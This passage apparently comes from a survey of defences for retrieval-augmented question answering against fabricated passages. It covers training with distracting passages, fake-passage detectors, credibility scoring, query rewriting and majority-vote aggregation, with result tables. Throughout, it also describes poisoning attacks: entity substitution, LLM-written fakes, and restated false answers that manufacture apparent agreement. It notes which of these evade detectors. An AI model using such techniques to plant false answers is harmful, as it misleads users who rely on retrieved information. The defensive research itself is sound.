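For the training set, Amiraz and colleagues used 800 questions with five passages each. In half of the examples, one passage contained the answer and the other four were as distracting as possible. In the other half, all five were distracting, but the model still had to give the right answer. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on ordinary search results. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, in percent, was:

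| Test questions | Condition | No fine-tuning | Ordinary search results | Hard distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No passage has the answer | 12.8 | 19.9 | 32.0 |
| Natural Questions | A passage has the answer | 56.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | No passage has the answer | 8.7 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| PopQA | A passage has the answer | 61.3 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | No passage has the answer | 39.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 |
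| TriviaQA | A passage has the answer | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| WebQA | No passage has the answer | 19.0 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| WebQA | A passage has the answer | 53.8 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

When no passage has the answer, the model can answer correctly only from memory. Training on hard distracting passages improved this ability on all four datasets, the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues wanted from T5. When a passage did have the answer, this training lowered scores by 3.4 points on Natural Questions and 3.9 on PopQA compared with training on search results.

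Which training is better overall depends on how often the retriever finds the answer. In the Natural Questions tests, it found no passage with the answer for about 37% of the questions, and the model trained on hard passages scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on ordinary search results. If the retriever had found the answer for more than about 78% of the questions, the model trained on ordinary search results would have scored higher.

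The smaller Llama 3.2 3B mostly avoided the trade-off. When a passage contained the answer, training on hard passages gave it the best score on three of the four datasets. Its overall accuracy after this training was 74.5% on TriviaQA and 49.7% on WebQA, compared with 64.7% and 41.3% after training on ordinary search results.

A model might escape the trade-off here because careful reading is enough to reject these passages, which either leave the question unanswered or present the wrong answer as hypothetical, uncertain or mistaken. A fake passage, however, states the wrong answer as fact. A model that has practised using its memory might resist such a passage better, or it might have learned only to notice when a passage gives no firm answer.

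### Training the system that chooses the documents

Another option is to leave the reader unchanged and train the retriever, which selects its documents. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Semantic Relevance* with counterfactual risk minimisation, a method intended to resist misleading evidence. They alter the question instead of the passage. For example, "Who is the CEO of Apple?" becomes a question from someone who believes that Steve Jobs still runs the company. An ordinary retriever may return pages that support the mistake.

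For each document, a language model answers several biased versions of the question, and the document's score is the share it gets right:

score = correct answers ÷ number of biased versions

If the model answers four of six versions correctly, the document scores 0.67. A smaller model learns to predict these scores and uses them to re-sort the search results. If even the best document scores too low, the system declines to answer. Liu and colleagues report that this method did much better on biased questions than strong retrievers and other re-sorting models.

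A high score doesn't always mean a document contains good evidence. If the language model learned who runs Apple during training, it may answer correctly whatever the document contains. The scores are most informative about subjects the model learned little about in training, where a false page is also most likely to mislead it.

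## Can a system detect or outvote fake passages?

A question-answering system can also score each passage for signs of fabrication, or look for an answer that many passages share. Both methods raised accuracy in published tests. However, detectors do much worse on fakes unlike their training examples, and looking for a shared answer helps only if the search returns enough true passages.

### Averaging confidence and trust

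For the 2021 version of ContraQA, Pan and colleagues trained a detector that reads a passage and returns a trust score, which is its confidence that the passage is genuine. The reader still proposes one answer per passage, with a confidence score of its own. The system averages the two numbers and returns the answer with the highest result:

combined score = 0.5 × answer confidence + 0.5 × trust score

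With invented scores for the Super Bowl question, the rule works like this:

| Passage | Answer | Answer confidence | Trust score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | February 7, 2016 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Fake | December 7, 2015 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The reader alone would choose the false date, but the true one has the higher combined score. The detector can change the answer only if the two passages differ more in trust than in confidence. If the fake had a trust score of 0.55, its combined score would be 0.685 and the false date would win.

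Pan and colleagues trained the detector on 10,000 labelled passages, which raised RoBERTa-large's exact-match (EM) score with four fake passages from 61.34 to 71.92. The model scored 80.01 with four unrelated passages instead, so the detector recovered a little over half of the extra loss caused by the fakes. Training it on only 500 labelled passages helped little. Needing so many labels is a practical obstacle, because outside an experiment somebody has to establish which passages are false before a detector can be trained on them.

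The detector was least accurate on the most harmful fakes, which were written by humans. It classified 72.86% of them correctly, compared with 78% to 90% of the fakes from BART-FG, the program that replaces phrases. When BART-FG replaced more phrases, its fakes misled the question-answering model more but were easier to detect. Someone who changed only the date in a passage would avoid most of the traces that these replacements leave and still plant the false answer.

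A trust score also applies to the whole passage, but a fake passage may still contain the right answer to a particular question. Giving it a low score does no harm when the real passage is also available. If the search misses the real passage, the low score may make the system less likely to choose the correct answer.

Pan and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same kinds of fakes. Understanding two equally good texts that contradict each other isn't enough to tell which is fake, so the detector must have used traces of editing or knowledge from pretraining. Any such traces may be specific to ContraQA's crowdworkers and to BART-FG.

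### A detector inside the reader

Hong and colleagues built the detector into Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), the T5-based reader that combines many passages. FiD's encoder turns each document into a set of vectors, and its decoder writes an answer from all of them. The detector is a single extra layer that reads the vectors of one document and predicts whether someone has altered it. It shares the encoder with the reader, and training minimises the sum of three losses:

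- The answer loss is high when the reader gives the correct answer a low probability.
- The classification loss is high when the detector labels an altered document as original, or the reverse.
- The contrastive loss compares the altered and original documents for the same question. It keeps the more numerous originals from dominating what the detector learns.

The system keeps suspicious documents, but training makes the encoder's vectors carry information about whether a document is altered. The decoder can use this information when it chooses an answer.

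The table gives exact-match (EM) scores on 1,830 test questions from Natural Questions, with five documents per question. The fake passages came from entity substitution. GPT-3.5 here is OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| System | 0% altered | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with the detector | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
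| GPT-3.5, told to find the fakes | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5, given the detector's verdicts | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

The detector barely lowered FiD's score on clean documents and raised it by 5.8 points when 35% of the documents were altered. With 25% altered, 95.8% of the documents it flagged were fakes (its precision), but it caught only 64.8% of the fakes (its recall).

GPT-3.5 detected fake passages only slightly better than chance. Hong and colleagues told it that some passages contained wrong information and asked it to find and ignore them. Its precision was 32.3% and its recall was 51.0%. Flagging passages at random would have given a precision of about 25%.

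GPT-3.5 scored 36.8 without any documents. With 35% of the documents altered, it scored lower than that even when it had the trained detector's output, so a user would have got more correct answers by turning off the search.

The verdicts may also have helped GPT-3.5 in some way besides exposing fakes. They raised its score by 3.1 points when no documents were altered, and by only 4.4 points when 35% were altered. The extra instructions in the prompt could account for some of the gain. FiD gained nothing on clean documents, so its improvement is better evidence that detection works.

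Hong and colleagues also matched the proportion of fakes in training to the proportion in each test. They argue that an operator could estimate the right proportion by sampling the web. If the estimate were wrong, or attackers suddenly published more fakes, the detector might do worse.

High precision also depends on fakes being common. With 25% of the documents altered, the precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine documents. If those error rates stayed the same in a collection of 10,000 documents with 100 fakes, the detector would catch about 65 fakes and wrongly flag about 95 genuine documents, so its precision would fall to about 40%.

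### New questions, new writers and new methods

A detector may be used on questions, writers of fakes, or methods of faking that were not in its training data. Hong and colleagues tested a detector on unfamiliar questions by training it on Natural Questions and testing it on TriviaQA. With 15% of documents altered by entity substitution, precision fell from 93.6% to 80.4% and recall from 61.3% to 57.8%. The detector still improved the answers, so it had learned more than the answers to its training questions.

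They used MacNoise to test the detector on fakes from a new model. GPT-3.5-turbo generated the training fakes, and the stronger GPT-4 generated the test fakes. They again trained the detector only on Natural Questions. The table shows EM with 35% of documents altered, on 256 questions from each dataset.

| System | Natural Questions, no detector | Natural Questions, detector | TriviaQA, no detector | TriviaQA, detector |
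|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 28.5 | 30.1 | 35.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 43.0 | 53.1 |

On TriviaQA, the detector helped both models considerably. GPT-3.5 still did better with no documents, scoring 64.1 on TriviaQA and 32.0 on Natural Questions.

FiD's small gain on Natural Questions is harder to explain. The detector found the GPT-4 fakes with a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 69.3%, about as well as it had found swapped names in the same questions. Yet it raised FiD's score by only 1.6 points, compared with 10.2 for swapped names. Some of the difference may be chance, since the gain for swapped names was only 5.8 points on the larger test set. The training also differed, with 20 documents per question for MacNoise and 50 for swapped names. And even when the detector identifies a fake, the reader may not find the right answer elsewhere.

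Testing the detector on GPT-4's passages changed the model but not the method of making fakes. Both models followed the same prompt, and the detector may have recognised the style that prompt required. To compare methods, Hong and colleagues trained one detector on passages with swapped names, one on passages written by a language model, and one on both. They conclude that a detector must be trained on both kinds of fake to handle both.

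In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, a fake-passage detector trained on data from the same domain as the test scored 99.7%, while one trained on data from elsewhere scored 64.8%. The score is the chance that the detector gives a random fake passage a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 50%. In the same paper, adding a misinformation warning to the question-answering model's prompt gave inconsistent results.

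### Credibility scores from a language model

A language model can check a passage against its existing knowledge, without training on labelled fakes. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to multi-step questions. It breaks each document into claims with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model then checks whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is true, and scores the claim from 0 to 10. For example, the claim that Albert Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics scores 0, although both Einstein and the prize are real.

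The system ranks the facts with a weighted average much like ContraQA's:

reliability = 0.4 × relevance to the question + 0.6 × credibility

It then links highly ranked facts into chains and answers from the best chains. Scoring each fact separately should let it keep the true parts of a partly false document.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, which they call ideal, the system receives the correct scores, 10 for Wikipedia documents and 1 for fakes. In the second, a language model assigns the scores. The table gives EM for Llama 3 8B with one fake document added per question.

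| Defence | HotpotQA, labels given | HotpotQA, model's scores | MuSiQue, labels given | MuSiQue, model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility stated in the prompt | 48.4 | 38.5 | 20.1 | 15.3 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 | 19.8 | 8.3 |
| Low-scoring documents removed | | 38.6 | | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG, answering from facts | 53.4 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 19.5 |

CrAM reduces the model's attention to documents with low credibility. Every method in the table improved on Llama's scores with no defence, which were 19.3 on HotpotQA and 3.3 on MuSiQue.

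The results with labels given don't show that any method can detect a fake, because a system with perfect labels could delete every document marked as fake and answer from the rest. Llama scored 49.9 on HotpotQA from clean documents, while ReliableRAG scored 53.4 with a labelled fake present, so the extra points must come from the way ReliableRAG organises evidence.

When the language model had to assign the credibility scores, ReliableRAG scored 1.7 points higher on HotpotQA and 4.2 points higher on MuSiQue than simply removing low-scoring documents. With 1,000 questions per dataset, the HotpotQA difference could be due to chance. TruthfulRAG looks for conflicts between facts and needs no credibility scores. It scored 38.1 on HotpotQA, close to the methods that had to estimate credibility.

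Judging single facts was also harder than judging whole documents. The model ranked a genuine document above a fake one 86% of the time, and a fact from a genuine document above one from a fake document 67% of the time. The 67% figure probably understates the model's ability, because the test counts every fact from a fake document as unreliable, including the true ones.

The scoring model had no training on these fakes, but by default it was the same model that wrote them, GLM-4-Flash, which weakens the test. It might recognise its own style or rate its own inventions as unusually plausible, so the effect could go either way. Jiang and colleagues tried other scoring models but didn't vary the model that wrote the fakes. In a simplified version of the system, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the scoring model raised the HotpotQA score from 34.4 to 41.3.

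A better scoring model still can't verify a fact it never learned. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-RAG* that filters that depend on a model's own knowledge work less well on subjects where the model knows too little to recognise a false text. People also most need search for these subjects.

### Asking the question in other ways

Agreement between sources can help even when the model knows nothing about the subject. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, start from the observation that large collections often state the same fact on several pages. If someone alters Barack Obama's birthplace on his own Wikipedia page, the page about his mother may still give the right one. Their system tries to find such pages in four steps:

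1. It searches with the original question, retrieves 100 passages and predicts an answer.
2. It counts the passages that contain that answer. If there are more than five, it accepts the answer.
3. Otherwise, it uses about ten new questions written by GPT-3 and retrieves 100 passages for each.
4. The reader answers the original question from each new set of passages. The system discards answers that fail the same count and takes a majority vote among the rest.

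In one example, an altered page states that the explorer Ed Stafford walked the length of the "Panthers River". Searching with the rewritten question "What river did Ed Stafford cross in 2010?" moves an unaltered page about the expedition to the top of the results, and the reader correctly answers "Amazon". A rewritten question can have a different answer from the original. One rewrite of a question about the year Picasso died is about the cause of his death, because a page that gives the cause may also give the year.

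Weller and colleagues altered between 1 and 100 Wikipedia articles per question by entity substitution. They included only questions that the reader had answered correctly from clean text, so every score would be 100 without fakes. FiD's EM scores were:

| Articles altered | TriviaQA, no defence | TriviaQA, with defence | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
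| 1 | 87.0 | 90.8 | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| 5 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 17.5 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 31.6 | 47.5 | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 33.2 | 2.6 | 9.1 |

The defence helped most on TriviaQA with 100 altered articles, where it raised the score by 19.4 points, but the system still lost two thirds of the answers it had originally got right. One altered article did about as much harm on Natural Questions with the defence (a score of 63.9) as five did on TriviaQA without it (61.7). More of the passages retrieved for TriviaQA contained the answer to begin with, so more true copies probably remained after the same number of articles were altered.

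Counting answers and finding new pages helped in different conditions. With one altered article on Natural Questions, counting answers in the original passages alone scored 65.3, slightly more than the full method. With 100 altered articles on TriviaQA, a plain vote over the new passages scored 28.9, so most of the gain came from the new pages.

Weller and colleagues altered only articles that the original question had retrieved, so any new article that a rewritten question retrieved was genuine. This made the new articles more reliable than they might be in a real attack, because an attacker who anticipated the rewritten questions could alter those articles too.

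The count can also support a false answer. If "Panthers River" appears in six altered passages, it passes the test just as "Amazon" would. The rule checks only for matching words, so a page that mentions a rumour to deny it still counts as support for the rumour.

Obscure subjects cause the opposite problem. If only two pages give the correct answer, that answer can never pass the count, and the rewritten questions can find few others. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that attackers more often target well-known subjects. But the scam shops imitated small brands, which suggests that obscure targets matter too.

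The method doesn't train on fakes, so it can't learn to rely on traces left by one editing program. But Weller and colleagues chose the threshold of five using questions with swapped names, and all their test fakes were also made by swapping names. Their results don't show how the rule handles passages written by a language model.

### When fakes supply the agreement

An attacker can easily create the appearance of agreement on a false answer. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* used GPT-3.5 to write documents that each restated a false answer in ten different ways. Adding one such document per question lowered FiD's EM on Natural Questions from 49.7 to 30.5, while adding an ordinary-looking article supporting the same kind of false answer lowered it only to 42.3. The restatements made up about 0.01% of the collection.

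Some defences come with a proof of how many fakes they can tolerate. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has a language model answer from each group. It then counts the keywords in these answers and has the model write a final response from only the frequent ones. A fake can influence only its own group's answer. If ten passages are split into ten groups, three fakes can corrupt at most three answers, but if they are split into two groups of five, three fakes could corrupt both. Larger groups give the model more evidence for each answer but make the vote easier to corrupt, and no guarantee is possible once corrupted groups outnumber clean ones.

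Tan and colleagues avoid generating many separate answers by comparing the passages as vectors. Their method forms subsets of n passages from the K that the search returned, and looks for a subset whose vector lies close to more than half of the others. It passes a weighted average of the vectors in that subset to the language model. If ε of the passages are fake, the clean subsets form a majority when:

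C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

Here C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are fake, 28 pairs (62%) are clean, meaning they contain no fakes. If three are fake, only 21 pairs (47%) are clean. With subsets of three passages, two fakes are enough to reduce the clean share to 47%. On MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions, the method answered 71% of questions correctly with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, and the attack succeeded only 1% of the time.

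The condition depends on the number of fakes and not on how they were written, which is an advantage over a trained detector. But the proof only limits how far the fakes can move the combined vector. A small movement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because two versions of a paragraph that differ only in a date can have almost the same vector.

Passages can give different answers to the same question and all be correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) gives the example of a question about a name shared by a basketball player and a professor. A simple vote would drop whichever person had fewer documents. The paper's method instead assigns a language-model agent to each document and has the agents debate their answers over several rounds. The aim is to discard misinformation but keep both answers when the documents describe different people.
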